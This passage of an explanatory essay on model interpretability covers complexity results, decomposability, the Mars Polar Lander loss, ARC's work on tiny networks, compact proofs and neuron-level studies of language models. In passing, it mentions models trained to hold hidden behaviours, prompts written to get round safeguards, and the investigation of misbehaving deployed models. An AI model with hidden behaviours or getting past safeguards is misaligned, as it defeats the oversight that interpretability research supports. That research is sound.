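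Linear classifiers are hard to analyse in this way only when their weights are long numbers. On a scorecard with 40 inputs worth up to 100 points each, the total can't exceed 4,000. A computer can process the inputs one by one, recording how many combinations reach each total, in about 160,000 steps. The same record shows whether an input ever matters. Barceló and colleagues prove that this kind of method works for counting whenever the weights are small whole numbers, and that a computer can approximate the count quickly even when they aren't. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for neural networks.

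"Easy" can also mislead, because it refers to a computer's work. A full tree with ten levels of questions has 1,024 leaves. If half are "yes" leaves, there are 262,144 pairs to compare, which would take a person about a month without stopping, at ten seconds a pair.

### One case can be harder than all of them

Bassan and colleagues prove that explaining a single decision is easier than explaining the whole model for linear classifiers, as people usually assume, but harder for trees and neural networks. Their results apply to one common kind of explanation, the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer.

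A rule that approves anyone with at least ten favourable answers out of 20 shows why. If all 20 of an applicant's answers are favourable, any ten of them guarantee approval, so the decision has 184,756 equally short explanations. In general, finding the shortest explanation of a single decision may require checking a huge number of candidates. But there is only one smallest set of answers that determines the decision for every applicant. For this rule, that set contains all 20 answers, because each answer is decisive for some applicant.

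Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest set of inputs for all cases is unique for any model whose answer varies. If changing several inputs together reverses an answer, then changing them one at a time must reverse it at some step, and the input changed at that step matters by itself in that case. For example, if a lender approves anyone who has a job or a home, someone with both can lose either one and still be approved, but after losing the job, they need the home. So an input that never matters by itself in any case never matters in combination either.

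This gives a simple procedure, which is to start with the full list of inputs and strike out, in any order, each one that never matters. A computer can do this quickly for a tree, but a network requires a separate proof for each input, which formal verification software can attempt. A reader may learn little from the result, because most trained models make at least some use of every input, so all 46 could remain on the list.

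The measure used by Barceló and colleagues describes the worst case in each family, and a particular network may be much easier, like the nine-parameter one that reduces to three formulas. They do not offer it as the right definition of interpretability. The ranking of models also depends on the question, so neither linear classifiers nor trees are simply more interpretable. Finding the shortest explanation of one decision is quick for a linear classifier but NP-hard for a tree, while exact counting is quick for a tree and hard for a linear classifier.

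Later work still relies on asking many separate questions. *ExplAIner* (2026) treats a model much like a database and proposes a language for users to write their own queries about it. The language deliberately allows some queries that take longer than polynomial time, because many useful explanations need it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) finds further kinds of global explanation whose structure makes them easier to compute than explanations of single cases.

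### Groups of parts that barely affect one another

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the same gap between parts and wholes long before these results. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system complex when it has many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. He argued that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction can't easily infer how the whole behaves. Such a person may believe that the parts explain everything in principle and still have to be a "pragmatic holist".

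Many complex systems are still tractable, and Simon argues that this is because they are nearly decomposable. Their parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has two at 18 and 26. Within hours, the first room settles near 20 degrees and the second near 22. Within days, the whole building settles at 21. One can predict a room's first few hours from the temperatures of its own cubicles, and the following days from a single temperature for each room. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) gives the mathematics that justifies treating the two timescales separately.

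Analysing a building room by room saves a great deal of work. If the building has 100 rooms of ten cubicles each, 499,500 pairs of cubicles might exchange heat. Treating the rooms separately leaves 4,500 pairs of cubicles within rooms to consider, and then at most 4,950 pairs of rooms.

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, but thought they were common in nature. A later commentary with the same title as Simon's article, *The architecture of complexity*, calls this a little optimistic. It argues that connections between groups are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

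The theorem concerns systems that change over time, whereas a trained model just turns an input into an output, so the theorem applies to models only by analogy. It has a simple counterpart for sums. If an additive model has ten pair terms and each adds or subtracts at most 0.1, a reader who ignores all ten will misjudge the total by at most 1. Whether that error is tolerable depends on the use. In the pneumonia model, one point can be the difference between a 10% and a 23% risk of dying. Many weak interactions can also outweigh a few strong ones. If all 1,035 possible pairs in that model contributed up to 0.01 each, they could shift the total by more than ten points.

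### When a whole is just the sum of its parts

In the most favourable case, the parts don't interact at all. The philosopher William Wimsatt set out what that requires. According to Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, a property of a whole is a mere aggregate of its parts' properties if it meets four conditions:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping some for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
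- Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property.
- Taking the whole apart into groups and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass meets all four conditions. For example, a pile of bricks weighs the same however one stacks it. Volume doesn't always meet them, because salt and water take up less room once the salt has dissolved. Wimsatt found very few properties that meet all four conditions under every way of dividing up the whole. More often, a property meets them for some divisions but not others.

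Wimsatt also shows how easily people mistake a property for an aggregate. When ideal amplifiers are connected in a row, the total amplification is the product of the separate ones, whatever their order. Real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose amplifier A multiplies a signal by ten but can't put out more than 20 volts, and amplifier B doubles it and can put out up to 100. A 1.5-volt signal that goes through A and then B becomes 15 volts and then 30. If it goes through B and then A, it becomes 3 volts and then 20, because A reaches its limit. Someone who had tested the amplifiers only on weak signals would have concluded that the order made no difference.

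The total in an additive model with one-input curves meets these conditions, so it is an aggregate of its terms. A reader can add the terms in any order or in groups, and no term affects another. But when a pass mark turns the total into a yes-or-no decision, each input's effect on that decision depends on all the other inputs. On the scorecard with a pass mark of 61, the one-point input changes the decision only when the others add up to exactly 60. This dependence makes some questions about a linear model's decisions hard to answer, even though its total is easy to reason about.

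A system that fails the conditions can still be understood. An electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of these oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the circuit's frequency from the properties of its parts and how they are connected. Wimsatt calls such systems "composed", a term he takes from the biologist Richard Levins. Their parts can be fully studied in isolation, but their behaviour depends on how the parts are arranged. In what Levins called "evolved" systems, the parts have developed together, and it may be unclear what the relevant parts are.

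### Two switches and one light

Exclusive-or is the smallest example in which knowing only one input gives no information about the output. For example, a hall light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Someone who sees only the first switch learns nothing about the light, because it is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. The same is true of the second switch, but someone who sees both switches knows whether the light is on.

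With 1 for "up" and "on", the rule is

x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 = 1/2 − 2(x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2)

The functional ANOVA selects the right-hand side, which has no separate term for either switch. The interaction accounts for all of the variance, compared with a third in the case of the lender who requires both a job and a home. An analyst who plotted the average effect of each input would see two flat lines and might drop both inputs from the model.

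Like the split of the lender's rule, this depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the first switch is up 90% of the time, the light is on 10% of the time when the second switch is up and 90% of the time when the second switch is down.

The example extends to any number of switches. Suppose 20 switches control one light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Someone who can see only 19 of the switches, whichever 19 they are, cannot tell whether the light is on. But someone who knows the rule for how the switches combine can immediately answer every question in the earlier table. Changing any switch always changes the light, so no switch is idle, and the light is on in exactly half of the cases (524,288).

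The same rule needs 1,048,575 questions when written as a decision tree, because every path has to include all 20 switches. A computer can still answer global questions about that tree in reasonable time for its size, but the tree is as big as a list of all the cases. The complexity results compare models of a given size and don't show which kind of model describes a particular rule most briefly.

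### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor. Investigators explained in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that the sensor was supposed to make the descent engines shut down when the leg touched the ground.

The sensors could also produce a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The legs were due to unfold while the lander still hung from its parachute, before the engines took over, so the software must have kept the false signal and acted on it later. With the engines off, the lander would have hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour, according to CBS News' *Lost In Space?*

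The engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in systems controlled by software, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that examining its components separately can't establish it. She uses the lander as an example of an accident in which no part broke. When the legs unfolded, they produced a signal that engineers knew to expect. The software treated it as a landing because its programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed.

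The official investigation places more blame on the software. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to a "vulnerability of the software to transient signals" and adds that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". Thomas Young, who led a separate review for NASA, said the software should have been designed to ignore such signals. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other causes, though it had little doubt about this one.

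These accounts are compatible. Leveson's description fits if the component is judged by its specification, and the board's fits if it is judged by what the designers of the whole system wanted. On either account, someone who read only the software could not have found the danger, because it also depended on what the legs do when they unfold.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, listed ways the descent could fail, including a false touchdown signal. But the contractor's description of the software's design and testing left them with no concerns. A full-scale test of the legs should have exposed the problem, but Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors had been wired incorrectly and gave no signal. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. When they later tested a similar lander, the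 sensors tripped in four out of five trials.

### Modules and interfaces

People build and maintain systems with far more parts than anyone can survey. They do this mainly by dividing a system into modules and defining interfaces, which fix what may pass between the modules.

Suppose the 20-input model consists of four modules, each of which reads five of the inputs and passes a yes or no to a final step. Each module has 32 possible input combinations and the final step has 16, so a complete check covers 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 cases. At ten seconds each, that takes 24 minutes, compared with 121 days for a 20-input model without modules.

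Simon makes the point with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 will do, because the thief can solve one dial at a time.

Modules also limit how much work a mistake destroys. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One has to start again after every interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, the first watchmaker completes only about 44 watches in a million attempts and takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch as the second. A person who works through a model by hand and makes a mistake once in every hundred steps gains as much from being able to check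 the result every ten steps.

The loss of the lander can even count in favour of modular design. An explicit interface might have required each leg to signal only when it was standing on something. Engineers could then have tested the legs against that requirement without the software, and judging by the later trials, the legs would probably have failed the test.

The check of 144 cases is valid only if the interface is complete, meaning that each module passes on nothing except its yes-or-no output. Information leakage in a concept bottleneck model violates that condition.

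The interfaces between a model's parts can also break down as people patch it. Creel describes an earlier proposal by Humphreys that a climate model is transparent if it can be divided into steps that are acceptable both separately and in combination. But scientists build climate models gradually, joining sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation and then patching whatever stops working. These patches, which programmers call kludges, fix local problems but have no theoretical justification. Creel warns that a model full of kludges may appear to follow a tidy overall algorithm even though the patches have changed that algorithm.

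## How far trained neural networks can be taken apart

Nobody designs the modules or interfaces of a trained neural network. Training adjusts all the parameters together, in small steps, to fit the training examples better. The network might still divide into parts that a person can understand. Researchers have looked for such parts in networks with a few dozen parameters and in language models with billions.

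### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to explain how neural networks behave, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC intends it as a test for anyone who hopes to understand large networks completely. ARC thinks researchers have worked too much on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

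ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.3, 1.9, −0.6 and 1.2, the right answer is the fourth position. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Each has a list of hidden units, h, which starts at zero. When a number x arrives, the network updates the list:

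new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

ReLU replaces negative results with zero, as in the nine-parameter network. W holds a weight for every pair of hidden units, and u holds one for each unit. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position,

scores = V·h

and its answer is the position with the highest score. With d hidden units and n numbers, there are d² weights in W, d in u and n × d in V.

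| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Multiplications in one run, at most | Accuracy | How well ARC can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 72 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 2,880 | 95.3% | In part |

The largest of the three needs 16² + 16 = 272 multiplications for each of the ten numbers it reads and 160 more for the scores, a total of 10 × 272 + 160 = 2,880. At ten seconds each, they would take eight hours. A patient person could do this on paper, but the network is far larger than the ones that people in Slack and colleagues' experiment failed to simulate, which had just over 100 operations. The calculation would show which position the network picks for one sequence, but it would not explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

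### Why the smallest network works

ARC also built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand, and it is easier to follow than the trained one. Call its two hidden units a and b:

- new a = ReLU(x − a + b)
- new b = ReLU(a − b − x)
- score for the first position: a − b
- score for the second position: b − a

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the first step gives a = 3 and b = 0. The second step gives a = 5 − 3 = 2 and leaves b at 0, because 3 − 5 is negative. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the smaller number is. After any two numbers, a holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and b holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. A reader can run this network, say what its units stand for at the end, and see that its answer is always right.

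The trained network has weights with the same signs but different sizes. ARC rescaled its hidden units, which doesn't affect its answers, and worked out which units are at zero for which inputs. This divides all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region,

second score − first score = r × first number − s × second number

where r and s are positive and differ from region to region. The network is right if this difference is negative whenever the second number is larger, and positive whenever the first is. In four of the regions, the sizes of r and s guarantee that. The other two contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers, and there r and s agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are so close that this small mismatch matters.

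ARC could calculate how often the mismatch makes the network wrong. The test numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so if each pair is a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The mismatch creates an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian between the line where the numbers tie and the line where the scores tie, and the network is wrong for points between the two lines. These points lie on both sides of the origin, so they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or about 1 pair in 13,000. ARC found nearly the same rate by running the network.

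The algebra is the same kind that reduced the nine-parameter network to three formulas. Anyone who has followed it knows how often the network fails and on which inputs, including pairs nobody has tried.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a model's performance as a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of overall accuracy deduced from the model's structure instead of from sample runs. Such estimates can be very poor. For example, before doing any analysis, someone might reason that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time. ARC uses two tests to tell good estimates from bad ones.

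One test compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate must typically be as close with no more computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights to create many variants of the network and averages the squared error over them. The explanation of the smallest network passes easily, because it takes only a handful of operations to produce an estimate that would require tens of thousands of samples to match.

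*Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around beating random sampling. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the model, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle.

The other test, surprise accounting, is stricter. It counts, in bits, how many coincidences an explanation relies on and how surprising the model's accuracy remains once someone has the explanation. A check that could equally well have gone the other way costs one bit. For the smallest network, the count is:

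- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of r and s is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the close agreement between r and s in the other two regions, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2^11

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left over because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC then compares the total with the amount of optimisation, also in bits, that training needed to find the weights. If the total is no larger, ARC says the model is fully understood. Nobody measured the optimisation in this case, but ARC finds 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make r and s almost equal.

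Surprise accounting rules out explanations that are only long lists. Checking every region separately works for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. A list of all the checks would still predict the accuracy correctly, but it would soon take far more bits than the weights.

Both test global understanding, since accuracy is an average over every sequence the network might receive. Neither requires a person to run the network or to name its hidden units, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its work. The tests also don't cover all of global understanding, because an estimate of accuracy can be good without showing which inputs the model gets wrong, though the explanation of the smallest network happens to show this.

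### From 32 parameters to 432

Even with three numbers and four hidden units, ARC considers an explanation that goes through every region too long to be adequate. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries in the network. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which take different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to a full understanding, but the analysis helped it build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99% instead of 98.5%.

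Going through the regions of the 432-parameter network is out of the question. Each of its 16 hidden units is either at zero or above it at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns. Most of these can never occur, but far too many can. ARC therefore looked for units with a meaning of their own, and started with units 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the others. They approximately follow these rules:

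- new unit 2 = unit 2 + unit 4
- new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

For a sequence that begins 3, 1, 5, they hold these values:

| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if they have all been negative. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeded it.

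Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 holds the largest number so far minus the newest. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest, and unit 1 leaves out the number before that. These differences are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

ARC extended this idea to a handmade network with 22 hidden units, which calculates all ten maxima that leave out one number and reaches 99% accuracy. In the same layout, 22 units require 726 parameters. So a hand-designed network can be easier to understand than the trained one even with more parameters.

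ARC has accounted for only 5 of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. Even the five descriptions are approximate, with more serious errors in those of the more complicated units. ARC therefore can't use what it knows about the parts to estimate the 95.3% adequately.

### The challenge since January

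ARC published a challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have done it. People outside ARC have found patterns in several more of the units, but mainly by watching the network run, whereas the challenge requires deducing such patterns from the weights.

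ARC itself has made progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered kind of neural network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method estimates a wide network's expected output more accurately than sampling does, without ever running the network. ARC compares its larger goal to a proof by induction, in which untrained networks are part of the base case.

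The 432-parameter network is both narrow and trained, and the paper lists narrow networks and trained networks as separate open problems. It isn't known whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on a narrow network as the required precision increases, even when the weights are random. For trained networks, the researchers expect to need a record of the training process to find the relevant structure in the finished weights.

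ARC also ran a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants received a network's weights and had to estimate its outputs with limited computation. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that running the network on well-chosen random inputs was still the best approach in that phase. The second phase, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

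Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the same gap for large models in *Returning to ARC*. Anyone can test how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for such facts. He puts the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network at less than 50%, and the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

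### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A mechanistic estimate comes with no guarantee. A stricter approach is to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and to judge an explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how close the bound is to the actual accuracy.

Suppose a network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Running it on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible sequences proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. But suppose someone discovers that the network gives every number a fixed score, whatever the other three are, and outputs the number with the highest score. The proof then needs only 63 comparisons, to check that each number scores higher than the one below it. If they all do, the network is always right.

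Suppose instead that 40 and 41 have swapped places in the ranking and everything else is in order. The network can only be wrong when both numbers appear, which happens in 47,630 sequences, so its accuracy is at least 99.7%. Further reasoning tightens this bound, because the swap makes no difference if a number above 41 is also present. That leaves 20,174 sequences that the network gets wrong, so its exact accuracy is 99.88%.

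In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues applied this method to one-layer transformers, which are small versions of the networks behind language models. They had trained these transformers to find the largest of several numbers, and they wrote several proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of the networks. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the accuracy a proof guarantees falls well below the true accuracy when the explanation behind it doesn't accurately describe the network.

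*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use compact proofs to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns the lowest accuracy consistent with both. The paper notes that without an explanation of the mechanism, the guaranteed accuracy is usually too low to be useful. It also cites later work with compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

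The main obstacle, which also stopped ARC at five units, is that an explanation leaves small errors and a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction. If 160 quantities are each off by 0.01, the errors could add up to 1.6. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be about 0.13, but a proof can't rely on that. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the guarantee with an argument about the typical case, which is close to what ARC now does. They also couldn't shorten much of the part of the proof that covers how the network turns the number it attends to into an answer, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about their networks from the proofs.

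### Whether a neuron has one job

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, whose hidden units researchers usually call neurons. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed pattern to that list, scaled by how strongly it fires.

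For years, most interpretability researchers believed that single neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) said that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's activity in terms of a larger set of cleaner features, which meant they were studying an approximation of the model.

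In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that this view rested largely on misread evidence. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because they can mean different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose job has expanded. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

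The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. An auditor who looks only at the strong activations will conclude that the neuron has one job, but an auditor who also looks at the weak activations may not. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the percentage as a rough indication.

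*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives firmer measurements, though only for one model, another Qwen model. Software agents wrote descriptions of its neurons, and a judge model used them to tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is useful, but less so for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out.

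In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less.

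This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could do one job in recipes and an unrelated one in legal documents without ever adding two concepts at once. But the finding makes such a neuron less of a problem, since the context shows which job it is doing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing how a model reaches an output takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. This is a practical reason to go back to neurons, since the autoencoder may offer little advantage.

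### What readable neurons leave open

If these findings hold up, language models are much closer to being decomposable than most researchers thought possible a few years ago. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that readable neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

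Decomposability in Lipton's sense also covers the calculations that connect the parts, and those may be harder to separate. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space. Neurons affect later neurons through that stream, so a neuron's output may be clear when it fires but overlap slightly with thousands of others by the time it reaches another neuron.

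The number of neurons is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few selected groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter at any moment, but the test left out one group of neurons that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts that group too and finds that the model needs about 12% of its active neurons to keep the rise in loss within the same limit.

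Across the 23 open models in the same analysis, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Caruana and colleagues could explain one patient's risk with fewer than 100 terms, whereas a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma model would have to cover about 286,000 neurons and how they act together to produce the prediction.

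Those figures imply that the model has about 1.3 million neurons, and therefore hundreds of billions of pairs in which one neuron could affect another in a later layer. Most of these effects may be negligible, but the 2.9% doesn't prove it, because it is an average over ordinary text. If a model's average loss is 2, and removing the weak activations adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.0005%. That is too small for such an experiment to detect, even if that token was the only one that mattered.

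Descriptions of neurons face a similar problem. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the reason for looking inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get round the model's safeguards. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on all of these.

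Even perfect descriptions of every neuron would not provide a global understanding of a network, just as they do not for a network built from logic gates. In ARC's small network, for example, units 2 and 4 have very clear meanings, but these did not lead to an estimate of the network's accuracy. No one has yet used readable neurons to predict how often a language model will solve maths problems correctly.

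For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigators need to explain misbehaviour in models already in use.

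The remaining obstacle is the reader's time. At one minute per description, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 11 years to read about every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, not including time to study the connections between them.

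## When the reader is a language model

A language model could read those descriptions far faster than a person. Researchers already use language models to read much smaller models. They print a trained model as text, show it to a language model and ask what the trained model would output for some input. Slack and colleagues used worksheets to give people much the same task, but a language model doesn't have to be recruited and can answer tens of thousands of questions.

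### Models designed for a machine to read

AI agents now do a growing share of data analysis, often with tools that present their results for people, for example as charts. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, therefore had coding agents design new kinds of model for a language model to read. Each design is a piece of Python code that can fit a model to data, make predictions with it and print it as text. The coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, repeats four steps:

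1. Rewrite the design.
2. Fit it to 65 datasets and measure how accurately it predicts.
3. Have a language model answer questions about the printed text.
4. Record both scores and try another idea.

Nine runs produced 467 working models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing methods.

For each question, the researchers generate data from a known formula, such as 3x0 + 2x1 plus some noise, with a third input that has no effect. A standard linear method fits this data as 2.98x0 + 1.97x1 + 0.03x2 + 0.01. The reader, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, sees only the fitted model's printed text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97, and a program marks the reply right or wrong, allowing for small numerical errors. A model's interpretability score is the share of questions the reader gets right.

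The search used 43 of the 200 questions as development tests, and the coding agents could read these questions. The researchers held back the other 157 to check whether a reader could work out the answers from the printed text.

To compare accuracy, they ranked all 483 models by their errors on each dataset, averaged the ranks and divided by 483. The best possible score is close to 0, and the worst is 1.

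| Model | Average accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance for tables of data | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, designed by a coding agent | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, designed by a coding agent | 0.36 | 80% |
| Decision tree with four leaves, designed by a coding agent | 0.59 | 71% |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.60 or worse | 69% |

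HingeEBM appears to avoid the usual trade-off, since it predicts almost as well as TabPFN and the reader does as well with it as with a four-leaf tree. But the tree's score is surprisingly low for a model that a person can run with two comparisons. One reason may be that some of the correct answers came from the formula behind the data. A reader can follow a crude tree perfectly and still get such a question wrong, so the score partly measures how well the model fits the data.

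### What the questions test

Singh and colleagues sort their questions into six categories. The table matches each one with the closest of the three standards. The percentages are averages over the tests in a category and cover all the models, old and new.

| Category | Typical question | Closest standard | Development tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point simulation | What does the model predict for this input? | Simulatability | 53% | 52% |
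| Complex function simulation | The same, for data with thresholds, curves or interactions | Simulatability | 62% | 71% (24 of the 27 tests) |
| Feature attribution | Which input matters most? | Decomposability | 90% | 62% |
| Sensitivity analysis | How much does the output change if this input rises by 1? | Decomposability if the model is a sum; otherwise it takes two runs | 74% | 60% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | What value of this input would produce a given output? | Global understanding, in part | 39% (two tests) | 47% |
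| Structural understanding | What range do the model's predictions cover? | Global understanding | 84% (two tests) | 56% |

The held-out results are more reliable because the coding agents had tuned their designs to the development tests. The reader did worst on counterfactual questions, which require working backwards from an output. People also found this hard when Rawshan and colleagues asked them to reverse a prediction.

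Some of the structural questions don't test global understanding. One type, for example, is about whether someone could calculate the model's output in a few operations, which depends on the model's size. On the questions that do concern all inputs, the language model correctly identified the input value with the highest prediction 33% of the time, the value with the lowest 34% of the time, the range of predictions 45% of the time, and whether raising an input raises or lowers the output 56% of the time. Most of these figures are lower than the 52% for running a single case, so the language model seems to have the same trouble as people in getting from one output to the model's overall behaviour.

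The comparison is rough, because most types of question have only three held-out tests and the results depend heavily on the details of each test. The reader passed 90% of tests on linear data with seven to nine active inputs but only 29% with two to four. It passed 88% of tests that asked how a one-unit change would affect the output, but only 33% when the question described the change as a decrease. Singh and colleagues don't explain these differences. If the size of the calculation were the main difficulty, the tests with fewer inputs should have been easier.

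### Printing one model and predicting with another

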